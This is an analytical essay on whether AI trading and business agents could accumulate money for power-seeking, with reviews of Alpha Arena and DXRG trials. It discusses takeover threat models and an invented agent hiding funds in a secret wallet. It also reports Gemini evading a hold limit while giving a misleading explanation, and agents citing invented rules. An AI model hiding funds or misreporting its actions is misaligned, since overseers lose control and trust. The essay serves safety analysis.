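# Can AI that trades, raises funds and runs businesses gather money for itself?

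## From paid jobs to a capability for gathering money

Companies and researchers have begun to give AI models real money to work with. Models now trade cryptocurrency, run shops, start companies and ask strangers for donations. To do any of this, a model has to work as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a browser, email, code or a payment account. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies its data, tools and memory and limits what it can do.

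Most of the people who run these trials want to find out whether AI can do the job. The results also bear on an older worry in AI safety about what would happen if an AI followed a power-seeking plan, in which it tries to gain or keep control that people have not given it. Almost any such plan would cost money. An AI could get the money by theft or fraud. It could also earn it through paid work, which, unlike theft and fraud, people want AI to do and are building the tools for.

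### The argument in steps

The argument that leads from paid work to power-seeking runs like this:

1. Several definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the stage of AI that some leading companies aim for, count how much economically valuable work an AI can do.
2. Economically valuable work includes trading, managing funds, raising donations and founding companies.
3. People in these jobs gather money. Employers, clients and investors pay them for it, much as a bakery pays a baker for bread.
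4. Money buys computing power, labour and services, and a power-seeking plan would need these.
5. So an AI that can do all paid work can gather the resources that a power-seeking plan would need.

The conclusion is about a capability and leaves open whether any AI would try to use it. It also depends on the word "all", while most of the definitions use only "most".

### Definitions that count work

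The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its 2018 Charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's newer *Our principles* keeps the AGI mission, but heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company now puts less weight on AGI and more on who holds power.

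*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the OpenAI Charter's definition alongside a similar one, "high-level machine intelligence". This term is common in expert surveys and covers systems that could match or beat a typical person in most professions, so it is based on occupations rather than economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) groups the two definitions together and adds a threshold from forecasting and risk work. AI meets this threshold if it could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not anyone has adopted it for those roles.

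*Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and sets the threshold at passing an "Economic Turing Test" for 50% of "money-weighted" jobs. Weighting jobs by money gives well-paid finance work a larger share of the total than counting workers would. The paper also mentions a requirement that ChatGPT generate $100 billion in profits before anyone can declare AGI. This requirement comes closest to measuring the ability to gather money, but the profits would go to OpenAI, not to the AI itself.

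*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the Charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the Charter compares AI with human workers without specifying the occupations or the quality, supervision, cost and time of the work. Supervision matters most here, because a trader who needs no approval for orders could easily send money somewhere else, while someone in the same occupation who needs a manager's approval for every order could not easily do so.

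Other definitions do not count work at all. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the cognitive abilities of a well-educated person as its standard and deliberately leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how. An AI could meet that standard without ever having raised money, so the argument cannot start there. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) instead requires an AI to outperform the best humans on some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion and business strategy. It does not require any particular share of all work. This seems a better starting point, because the question here is whether AI can do a handful of money-gathering jobs, and its score across the whole economy is a poor guide to that.

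### What the money would buy

Carlsmith counts money among the resources that are useful for a very wide range of goals. An AI could use it to rent computing power and run more copies of itself, or to train new systems. It could also pay people, including people willing to do illegal work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how wealth already turns into influence over culture and politics through advertising, buying media outlets, lobbying, campaign donations and corruption. Its examples are wealthy individuals and companies, but an AI with money could buy influence in the same ways.

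The five steps leave out how much money an AI can make, and the amount matters a great deal. An agent that clears a few hundred dollars a month could rent a modest server, but Carlsmith notes that a computer chip factory costs billions. The finding that AI can make money is therefore too imprecise to support the conclusion.

### Who has argued that an AI could finance itself

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on the "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, lists six: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Economic productivity is included because it would make money that the AI could spend on taking over the world. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a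 critique of Bostrom, gives the same list.

According to *Superintelligence 8*, however, Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A very good trading agent would fall far short of that. In the discussion under the summary, one reader imagined an AI that gathers trillions of dollars by trading shares, and remarked that this would give significant power to its masters. Another replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets rather than let a single actor dominate them. Neither had any data, but they identified two of the most important issues, which are who owns the winnings and who can stop the trading.

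*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, then Carlsmith's colleague at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumes no superpowers, only AI with roughly human skills that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. Its argument rests on how many copies could run. If training such a system takes 10^30 computing operations and running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year each. The copies could do paid work, and the earnings could buy or rent hardware for more copies. Karnofsky mentions quantitative traders (people who trade by mathematical models) among the skilled workers these AIs might match. He thinks it quite possible for the AIs to amass huge resources quickly, but concedes that it is hard to say how quickly.

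Those figures all estimate the number of copies, not their income. The essay goes from "each could earn a lot" to "together they could earn an enormous amount", which is plausible for some kinds of work but doubtful for trading. A trader's profit comes largely from other traders' mistakes, so three hundred million equally good traders cannot each earn what one of them earns today.

Karnofsky is more specific about accounts and ownership than Bostrom is in his list. He writes that human allies could rent servers and buy property for the AIs, and that the authorities would find it hard to detect the danger because everything would officially belong to people. In footnotes he adds that an AI might rent servers by impersonating a customer, or sign an agreement digitally and pay from a bank account or in cryptocurrency. He does not explain how the AI would get the bank account, which banks' identity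 rules could make difficult.

Carlsmith devotes only a few lines to money, but they are the most careful of the three discussions. He writes that an AI could steal, invest, sell products and services, or try to gain influence over wealthy people. How much it could get depends on its starting position, its capabilities, and the constraints and competition it faces. Elsewhere in the report, he gives an example of an easy case in which an AI tries to open a Bitcoin wallet and the lab notices and shuts it down. This example is in tension with Karnofsky's footnotes, because a self-financing AI would need to open an account, and people can catch it when it tries.

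### Three objections

The first objection is that the profits an employee makes belong to the employer. A trader who makes $50 million for a bank receives a salary and a bonus, and an AI doing the same job doesn't receive even that. The money belongs to the account holder, the person or company named on the account and legally responsible for it. However good the AI is, its success makes the account holder richer. This is the strongest objection to the argument because it holds even if the AI has all the skill claimed for it.

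Karnofsky imagines AIs that seem to be hard at work for a company while they use its servers for their own ends or send money to outside accounts. Some lawyers' proposals would also allow companies without human owners. But to gather money for itself in these ways, an AI would need deception, willing accomplices or a change in the law, as well as the ability to do the job.

AI could automate most economic roles, even 90% of them, without automating the work of fund managers and founders. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) gives some reason to think this might happen. It models which tasks firms will hand over to AI, scoring each for technical readiness and for the harm a failure would do. In the model, AI assists with binding contracts and financial audits, but a human reviews the work and bears the main liability. Running a fund or a company involves many contracts and audits. But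 the model assumes how firms will behave, and they could hand over more of this work if the savings were large enough.

An AI could also become good at gathering money long before it met any of the definitions. Trading and fundraising happen largely on screens, where AI works well, and the last 10% of jobs it learns to do might be ones like plumbing and nursing. The share of all jobs an AI can do is therefore weak evidence of whether it can gather money, and the only way to find out is to look at the money-gathering jobs themselves.

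Competition is the remaining difficulty. A trader or a business needs an edge, a repeatable advantage that yields profit after fees and beyond luck. If rivals can rent the same model, much of that edge disappears. Carlsmith notes more generally that an AI's success depends on the opposition as well as on its own ability, and expects the opposition to have AI too. Karnofsky considers the objection that widespread access to AI would create a balance of power. He answers that this is little comfort if the AIs coordinate and share goals that differ from ours, because the outcome would then depend on the total resources of AIs against those of humans. That may be right about a conflict, but it does not explain where any one agent's profit would come from when all its competitors are equally good.

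The objection is probably strongest for trading. A café can still have customers if the café across the street uses the same model, although its profit margins may shrink.

### Directable money

The ownership objection suggests measuring something other than profit. Call it directable money: money an AI can spend on its own choice without a person being in a position to stop it. As a formula,

directable money = (income − costs) × share

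where the share is the fraction of the profit that the AI can spend in this way. Costs include the inference cost, which is what it costs to run the model while it works. It is easy to forget, since it never shows up in a shop's till.

In an invented example, an agent runs an online shop for a year and sells $100,000 worth of goods. Stock, postage and fees come to $70,000 and inference to $10,000, leaving a profit of $20,000. The owner holds the bank account and can freeze it at any time. But the agent has moved $1,000 into a self-custodied wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, with no bank or exchange in between. Only the agent has the key, and the owner doesn't know the wallet exists. The share is 5% of the profit, and the directable money is $1,000. If the owner finds out in time and shuts the agent down, both fall to zero.

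Changing the numbers shows how the formula behaves:

| Invented case | Income | Costs | Profit | Share | Directable money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shop as described | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 5% | $1,000 |
| Ten times the business, owner in full control | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 | 0% | $0 |
| A costlier model, nobody in control | $100,000 | $110,000 | −$10,000 | 100% | None |
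| The original shop, nobody in control | $100,000 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 100% | $20,000 |

The agent with the best business has no money it can direct, and neither does the free agent, which loses money. A result would be worrying only if the same agent had both the skill to make money and the freedom to decide how to use it.

The formula leaves out other people's capital. An agent that manages $10 million for clients and breaks even scores zero, but if nobody could stop it from moving the $10 million, that would be the figure to worry about. The formula also deducts every recorded business expense, so if an agent buys computing power for the business and uses some of it for its own purposes, none of that spending counts as profit. A low figure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high figure is of danger.

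### Four questions for any trial

Few people who let an AI handle money publish a figure for the share, so in practice it has to come from the details of the set-up. Four questions bring out most of what matters:

- Did the AI make money after all costs? Sales, or a rising balance before fees and inference, are not enough. A short winning run may also be luck.
- Whose capital did it use? An agent that starts with a sponsor's $10,000 has not shown that it could have raised the $10,000. This question also catches the client money that the formula misses.
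- In whose name was the account? The account holder has the legal claim to the proceeds, whatever the agent did to earn them.
- Who could stop it? The owner is the obvious candidate, but a bank or an exchange may be able to freeze the funds, and whoever runs the harness can usually switch the agent off. What counts is whether any of them would notice in time.

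## Alpha Arena and other trading contests with real money

Trading is the easiest way of gathering money to test. A model needs no staff, stock or customers to trade, and its account balance shows within days whether it gained or lost money. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, from Nof1, a start-up that builds AI for financial markets. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company's own account, describes the design of the first season.

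Season 1 ran for 17 days, from 18 October to 3 November 2025. Six models took part: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, xAI's Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Each received $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid, an exchange where anyone can check the record of trades.

Every two or three minutes, the harness sent each model the same instructions and market data (prices, volumes and some standard indicators), along with the state of its own account. The model then chose to bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold or close a position. It also gave the size of the bet, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the prices at which it would get out. It had no news, no web search and no record of its earlier decisions beyond the positions still open.

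Nof1 wanted to know whether a language model could trade "with minimal guidance", but it ended up giving the models a fair amount. In early runs, they traded constantly for tiny gains that fees wiped out. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan for every trade and encourage fewer, larger bets. It also had to reverse the order of the price data, because several models read the newest-to-oldest list as oldest-to-newest, even when the prompt explained the order. The results therefore partly reflect how Nof1 set up the test.

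### A leveraged trade, step by step

The models traded perpetual contracts on crypto coins. A perpetual contract is a bet on an asset's price with no expiry date, usually made with borrowed money. The trader never owns the asset. A trader who "goes long" gains when the price rises, and one who "goes short" gains when it falls.

Leverage is the size of the position relative to the trader's own deposit. If the deposit is $1,000 and the leverage is 20, the position is worth $20,000, and a price change of 1% changes the deposit by 20%. A move of 5% in the wrong direction would use up the deposit. In a liquidation, the exchange closes the position by force a little before that point, while some of the deposit is left.

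Nof1 published the record of one real trade, in which Claude went long on bitcoin on 19 October. The arithmetic, before fees, goes like this:

- Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin's worth of contracts at $108,026, a position of $66,976. Its whole account was worth $10,259 at the time.
- With leverage of 20, the deposit was $66,976 / 20 = $3,349.
- Claude set an automatic exit at $111,000. The gain there would be 0.62 × ($111,000 − $108,026) = $1,844. So a price rise of 2.75% would add 55% to the deposit.
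- It set another exit at $106,361 to limit the damage if the price fell. The loss there would be 0.62 × ($108,026 − $106,361) = $1,032.
- The exchange would liquidate the position at $103,972, only 3.75% below the entry price.

Bitcoin reached the upper exit after 15 hours and 44 minutes. Claude reviewed the position 443 times during that period and held it each time. The trade was a good one, but Claude later lost a large part of its money.

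### Who made money in Season 1

Only Qwen and DeepSeek finished with a profit. Published accounts agree on those two but differ on the four models that lost money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, while ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, posted.

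| Model | Final balance from Protos' figures | Final balance in ForkLog |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog mentions that the contest's website showed worse figures than the founder's post but doesn't explain why. The percentages in a later Chinese overview, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), match those in Protos. The disagreement makes little difference to the overall result, since the six models together lost 28% of their $60,000 by one set of figures and 30% by the other.

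Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38, according to Protos, and Qwen made 43, according to Sina. Gemini's many trades cost it $1,331 in fees, roughly a quarter of what it lost. Most of the rest must have come from bets that went wrong. Qwen paid more in fees, $1,654, on less than a fifth as many trades, because exchanges charge a percentage of the position and Qwen's bets were bigger. Its fees averaged about $38 per trade, and Gemini's less than $6. Without fees, Qwen would have made about $3,900 instead of $2,232.

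These balances also exclude the cost of inference. One call every two or three minutes for 17 days is about 8,000 to 12,000 calls per model. At an assumed one cent a call, that would cost around $100, a fifth of DeepSeek's $489 profit. The same bill would be trivial for an agent trading $10 million, so inference cost matters mostly for small accounts.

### Season 1.5: more money, more conditions

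Nof1 started a larger round in November 2025. Eight models traded contracts that follow the prices of American technology shares, such as Tesla and Nvidia, for about two weeks. The total stake was $320,000, as ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025) reported at the launch. Each model had a separate $10,000 in each of four conditions, which Sina describes:

- a baseline with no special constraint
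- "Monk Mode", with strict rules for cutting losses
- "Situational Awareness", in which a model could see its rivals' balances and rankings
- "Max Leverage", for trading with as much borrowed money as possible

The outcome was worse than in Season 1. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the capital, or roughly $107,000, according to a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in the condition where it could see its rivals and 12.11% across all four conditions, by Sina's count.

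In its winning condition Grok placed 158 trades. Qwen, with the same prompt, placed 1,418. A simple calculation shows how much that difference can cost. Suppose the exchange charges 0.05% of the position to open a trade and 0.05% to close it (an assumed fee, not the contest's), and suppose each position is as large as the whole balance. Then every completed trade costs 0.1%, and if the trader's bets neither win nor lose, $10,000 shrinks to

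$10,000 × 0.999^n

after n trades. For n = 158 this leaves $8,538. For n = 1,418 it leaves $2,420, and the trader would have to quadruple that just to get back to the start.

Leverage makes this worse, because the fee also applies to the borrowed part of the position. If each position were five times the balance, 158 trades would reduce $10,000 to about $4,500. Nof1 introduced leverage in Season 1 partly to offset fees, but it multiplies gains and fees alike. Waiting for larger price moves helps, because the possible gain on each trade is then larger relative to the fee.

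Qwen had won Season 1 with 43 trades. A trading habit that changes this much between two seasons a few weeks apart is hardly reliable.

### Whether 17 days can separate skill from luck

On 27 October 2025, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. If the contest had ended that day, both would have looked like brilliant traders. On 31 October, Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025) still listed DeepSeek at $14,764. Three days later, DeepSeek had $10,489.

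Ross (2025), in *Zero alpha*, tested how easily random trading could match the peak. He wrote a program that traded the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades, and ran it many times. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model had done by late October. By the end of the contest, the models' results were well within the range of the random runs.

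The 10% figure makes the best model's result look more impressive than it is, because that model was the best of six. If one random trader has a 10% chance of such a result, the chance that at least one of six independent random traders achieves it is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. The models weren't independent, since they traded the same coins at the same time, but one trader in a group will still usually look good by chance. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* similarly argues that stock-pickers rarely keep beating the market, and that the easiest explanation for those who do is survivorship bias, which comes from looking only at the winners.

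There is also a general reason why 17 days is too short. Traders measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, S, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the typical size of its yearly swings. Over T years, the expected gain grows in proportion to T, while the swings due to luck grow only with √T. The strength of the evidence for skill is therefore about

S × √T

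and statisticians usually want this to be at least 2. For 17 days, √T is 0.22. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which would be a respectable long-run record for a fund, scores 0.22 after one season of Alpha Arena and needs four years to reach 2. To pass in 17 days, a trader would need a Sharpe ratio above 9.

By the same calculation, a model with a real but modest edge could easily have lost money in Season 1, and its edge would not have shown in the results. Ross's simulation gives no reason to believe the models have skill, but it doesn't show that they lack it.

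Season 1.5 is weaker evidence than its 32 results suggest. All 32 accounts traded the same handful of shares in the same fortnight, so there were far fewer than 32 independent trials. If each result were an independent fair coin toss, six or fewer profits would turn up about once in 3,700 attempts. But random trading with leverage is worse than a coin toss even before fees, because a gain of 50% followed by a loss of 50% leaves 75% of the money. The models most likely had no edge and paid a lot to trade.

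Short contests are better at revealing habits, since each model makes thousands of decisions. Nof1 found that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so often. Qwen reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but their confidence had no apparent relation to how well they traded. A bias toward rising or falling prices is another reason to distrust the rankings, because a model that nearly always bets on rising prices will look skilled whenever prices rise.

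### Other contests

Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, has tracked 11 contests of this kind. According to ThinkAdvisor, he found that at least one model made money in every contest, but the median model made money in only two. The median is more useful because it doesn't depend on picking a winner afterwards, though even a profitable median could just mean that the market went up.

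Moran thinks most of these contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. He expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster, cheaper execution of orders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, reported no lasting edge among the AI trading bots he follows, but added that outsiders would not hear about a successful one for a while. This is a weakness of all public evidence about trading, because people who find an edge have good reason to keep quiet, while losing does a start-up little harm if the contest brings it attention.

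A longer test comes from Hong Kong. In HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded major currencies, precious metals and an American share index for six weeks. The school calls this live trading, though its announcement leaves open whether the $100,000 was real money. Results ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. Moonshot AI's Kimi and ByteDance's Seed also did well, GPT-5.4 took little risk and roughly broke even, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost substantially. (In one passage the school credits Kimi rather than Qwen with the strongest return.)

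The models that traded most again did poorly. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while the three leaders each made 500 to 800. But trading less did not guarantee good results either, since Grok made only about 200 trades and was not among the leaders.

Six weeks is still a short test. By the formula above, a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1 would score only 0.34. DeepSeek finished second in Season 1 of Alpha Arena and last in Hong Kong. Grok lost about half its money in Season 1, and a newer version won Season 1.5. Qwen came closest to a consistent record by winning both Season 1 and Hong Kong, but it was a different version in a different market each time, and it didn't win Season 1.5 in between. The models in Hong Kong date from early 2026 or before, and AI companies have since released stronger ones that could do better.

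### Why academic benchmarks look more favourable

Some academic tests have produced much better results. Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) conclude in *When Agents Trade* that agents consistently beat "buy and hold", the strategy of buying an asset once and leaving it alone. They ran four agent designs, each with five models, in August and September 2025. The agents traded shares in Tesla and the drug company BioMarin, as well as bitcoin and ether, and made one decision a day.

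These were paper accounts, which combine real prices with pretend money. The daily return in the study is

r = w × (P_today − P_yesterday) / P_yesterday

where P is the price and w is 1 for "buy", −1 for "sell" and 0 for "hold". The formula has no term for fees. At the 0.05% assumed earlier, an agent that switched sides every day would pay about 6% over the two months, more than the best bitcoin result in the study, a gain of 5.02%.

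The study's own results also don't support its conclusion well. Tesla rose 46.88% in the period, while the best agent trading it gained 40.83%. Across all four assets, only 23 of the 80 combinations of agent design, model and asset beat buy and hold. Sixteen of the 23 were on BioMarin, whose shares fell, so an agent could beat buy and hold by staying out of the stock. Five more came from a single design trading ether. That design returned exactly 39.66% with every model, so its result evidently came from something other than the model.

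Qian and colleagues make a stronger case on risk. Their best Tesla agent had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47 and smaller losses along the way than buy and hold. But buy and hold scored 6.00 because Tesla stock did very well over those two months, so very little of the agent's score can be credited to skill.

Yu, Li and You (2025) draw more cautious conclusions in *LiveTradeBench*. They gave 21 models live prices and news for 50 days and let them divide a simulated portfolio either among 15 American shares and funds, plus cash, or among bets on a prediction market, where people wager on events. Models that ranked high on a popular chatbot leaderboard didn't necessarily trade well, although some models made good use of the news. Here too, rearranging the portfolio cost nothing. The models couldn't bet on falling prices.

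Compared with those in Alpha Arena, the agents in these two benchmarks had news to read, made decisions less often or traded without borrowed money, and paid nothing to trade. Any of these differences could explain better results. The designs differ in too many ways to tell which matters most, but free trading clearly favours the simulated accounts.

Another problem with tests on past prices is that a model trained on text from 2024 may already know which shares did well that year. Yu and colleagues class StockBench, another academic benchmark, among the tests that use historical data. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* describes how a team at Tsinghua University tried to stop models from using such knowledge by hiding the identity of every share. Ten models managed portfolios of Chinese shares over a period from the start of 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the market index, and Qwen 3.6 Plus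 gained 85.3%, compared with 36.9% for the index.

The team then removed the part of each return that came from holding types of shares that happened to do well in the period. The remainder, which measures skill at picking individual shares, was 0.2% for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models. Qwen was one of those nine, although it gained more than twice as much as the index, so a model that beats the market, even for two years, may still have no skill at picking shares.

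### Who controlled the money

Nof1 advertised "zero human intervention", and nobody approved the individual trades. But the company supplied all the capital, and its software called the models and passed their orders to the exchange. The models could only open, hold and close positions, and had no command for withdrawing money or sending it to another account. Nof1 could have stopped any model from trading by no longer calling it. The models had wide freedom to trade and could lose the money, but they had no evident way to take it, so their directable money was zero even when they were ahead.

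In tests before Season 1, Nof1 temporarily limited Gemini 2.5 Flash to three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it couldn't hold a fourth time. The model then issued a command to change its trading plan, gave a bland reason in the field Nof1 provided for explanations, and went back to holding. The stakes were negligible, but an overseer who read only the official explanations would have missed what the model was doing.

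Azhang told Bloomberg, in a report published on ThinkAdvisor, that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need an elaborate harness and data platform. The results so far support the first claim, but the second also promotes Nof1's business, which is a system for people who want to build trading agents.

Season 2 had not begun by late November 2026, according to Sina. Nof1 plans to use its own models, give them web search and more time to reason, and run longer contests that compare them with simple strategies such as buy and hold. It has the money for this. The two seasons lost about $125,000 in trading, and in May 2026 SUI Group, a listed company that invests in the cryptocurrency SUI, announced that it had co-led a $15 million funding round for Nof1. SUI Group presented the models' losses as proof that trading needs specially trained AI.

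## Thousands of trading agents funded by their users

Alpha Arena tested a handful of models with the organiser's money. DX Research Group (DXRG), which builds trading platforms for AI agents, has run much larger trials in which users supplied both the money and the instructions. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers two of these trials and reports that neither system had an edge. The researchers work for DXRG and had an incentive to find that its product made a profit, so this result is easier to believe.

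The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Users funded 3,505 accounts with 4,984 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Their agents traded 12 memecoins, which are joke tokens with no business behind them. In the second system, DXAP, agents trade perpetual contracts on Hyperliquid, the exchange that Alpha Arena used. The DXAP figures cover 8 June to 15 August 2026, when around 100 agents were active at a time. Most had simulated accounts of $10,000. Only six users traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000.

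### What an agent sees and does in a turn

Every agent in DX Terminal Pro ran on the same model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and had a turn about every five minutes. An earlier paper by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, describes the steps:

1. The harness wrote a fresh prompt with the price, trading volume and number of holders of each coin, the account's balance and the agent's recent decisions.
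2. It added the user's wishes. Users set five sliders from 1 to 5, for how often to trade, how much risk to take, how large to make each trade, how long to hold and how widely to spread the money. They could also write a strategy in their own words.
3. The model chose exactly one action: buy, sell or observe.
4. Software checked the order against the balance, the user's maximum trade size and other limits, and blocked it if it failed.

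DXAP has the same sliders, but its agents have ten tools and take their turns every 15 minutes to four hours.

Users of DX Terminal Pro could change the agent's settings, pause it, withdraw any ether that was not in coins, or sell everything in an emergency, but they could not choose trades. The agent could only swap coins and had no way to withdraw money or change its own settings, so its directable money was zero, as in Alpha Arena. The new element is the users' money, but the company attracted it, not the agents. DXRG (2026) announced at the launch that more than 1,500 people had deposited over $6.1 million.

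Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In tests before the launch, agents mentioned fees in 3% of their reasoning when a sentence about trading fees was in the prompt's eighth paragraph. When Barton and colleagues moved it to the first paragraph, the figure rose to 74%, and many agents avoided trading because of the fees. Agents also justified 57% of their sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A". New wording cut this to 3% in tests, though agents again invented some rules in the live run.

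### How the typical account lost half while 92% of the ether came back

Only 16.2% of the accounts in DX Terminal Pro finished in profit, and the median account ended with 49.2% of its deposit. Yet users withdrew a total of 4,589 ether, 92% of what they had put in.

Both can be true because the median counts accounts, while the 92% counts ether. Suppose nine users deposit 1 ether each and get back 0.49, and a tenth deposits 41 and gets back 41.59. Together they deposit 50 ether and withdraw

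9 × 0.49 + 41.59 = 46

which is 92%, although the median account has lost half its money and only one in ten has made a profit. These numbers are invented, but large accounts that won, or that kept most of their ether out of the coins, would produce the same pattern.

The market was also open only to the agents. When an agent bought a coin that later collapsed, most of the ether it paid went to agents that had sold in time. The agents as a group could not take out more ether than had gone in, so the 92% doesn't show how skilled they were.

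Fees could explain a good part of the missing 8%, but they explain little of the median account's loss unless small accounts traded far more for their size than large ones. Each swap cost 2.3%, so buying a coin and selling it again left 0.977², or 95.5%, of the money. About fifteen such round trips would halve an account even if prices never moved. Across all accounts, however, trading came to about $20 million, and 2.3% of that is $460,000, at most 7.5% of the deposits.

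Much of the loss probably came from agents buying what other agents were buying. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a coin called FEET within one hour. They could not communicate, but each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the next agents saw. The agents also sold in waves. In the largest wave, they sold a coin called POOPCOIN 438 times, typically less than ten seconds apart. Thousands of copies of one model mostly took money from each other, and Karnofsky's millions of copies probably would too if they all traded.

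Instructions seem to have made some difference. Users who specified exit conditions or changes to the settings made a profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among 87 owners who used the sliders and written strategies but never the chat, 41% made a profit. Users weren't randomly assigned to these groups, so careful users may have made better choices in general.

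Profit may not have been every user's aim, either. According to MEXC's *DX Terminal Pro Review* (2026), participants could claim tokens afterwards, and 80% of the weighting depended on how much their accounts had traded. Users who expected such a payout would have had a reason to trade often despite the fee. The review is a weak source, though, because it counts 16 coins instead of 12.

### The second fleet against human traders

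DXAP avoids two unusual features of the first trial, the high fee and the memecoins, but its agents still lost money. In the week to 15 August, 15% of them made money, compared with 53% of a sample of retail accounts on Hyperliquid. Over the last four days of that week, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% of the retail traders'. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000, most of it pretend money. Without fees, it would still have lost $148,000.

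The comparison group tends to make human traders look better than they are. DXRG drew it from the exchange's public leaderboard, which covers traders who opted in, according to Trading Strategy's software documentation page *LeaderboardEntry*. The leaderboard's figures can also mislead. Protos' *Hyperliquid leaderboards confuse traders as HYPE hits all-time high* describes a trader whom the leaderboard credited with over $400 million in monthly profit despite no trading that month. Waqar (2026), in *AI bots promise profits while you sleep, but risks remain wide awake*, cites a warning from Britain's financial regulator that about 80% of customers lose money on contracts for difference, a similar kind of leveraged bet. Bots may well run some of the "human" accounts, too.

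A single week is also very little evidence. About 78% of the agents' bets were on rising prices, compared with 60% of the retail traders', so a falling market alone would have put the agents behind. The loss over seven weeks is harder to dismiss, as is the fact that no user was in profit on 12 July. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation filled every order at the displayed price, ignored the regular payments that holders of perpetual contracts make to each other, and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would.

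### Where the trades went wrong

Barton and colleagues examined 6,400 closed positions in DXAP and sorted them into six groups by how much the price had been moving before the trade. Median leverage was 5 in every group. At that leverage, a typical hourly price move in the calmest group, 0.31%, changes the money set aside for the trade by about 1.5%. In the wildest group, the typical move was 1.75%, which changes that money by almost 9%. To keep the same risk in both groups, an agent would have to cut its leverage from 5 to about 0.9 in the wildest. The agents instead tended to open slightly larger positions in wilder markets. In the calmest group, 0.7% of positions ended in liquidation, compared with 4.3% in the wildest, and the median return fell from −0.11% to −0.98%.

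Users had set much of this risk in advance. Each step of the risk slider raised leverage by about 0.4, and agents mostly complied when a user's strategy named a figure. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that followed momentum (buying what is already rising, for example) with the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. These agents held only about 11% of the positions. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

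DXRG tried to make the agents more careful by requiring them to work out and state how far the price could move before liquidation. They did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and bet just as much as before. Positions opened with the distance stated ended in liquidation more often than the rest, 5.8% against 1.2%. The paper's explanation is that agents tended to state the distance when they were already planning an aggressive trade. That seems plausible, so the comparison cannot show that stating the distance does harm, but there is also no sign that it helps.

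The written strategies were also an unreliable control. In DX Terminal Pro, the frequency slider limited trading even when users wrote instructions to trade more, but in DXAP the text routinely overrode the slider. One DXAP agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. The paper concludes that limits on risk belong in the software that places the orders, rather than in written instructions to the agent.

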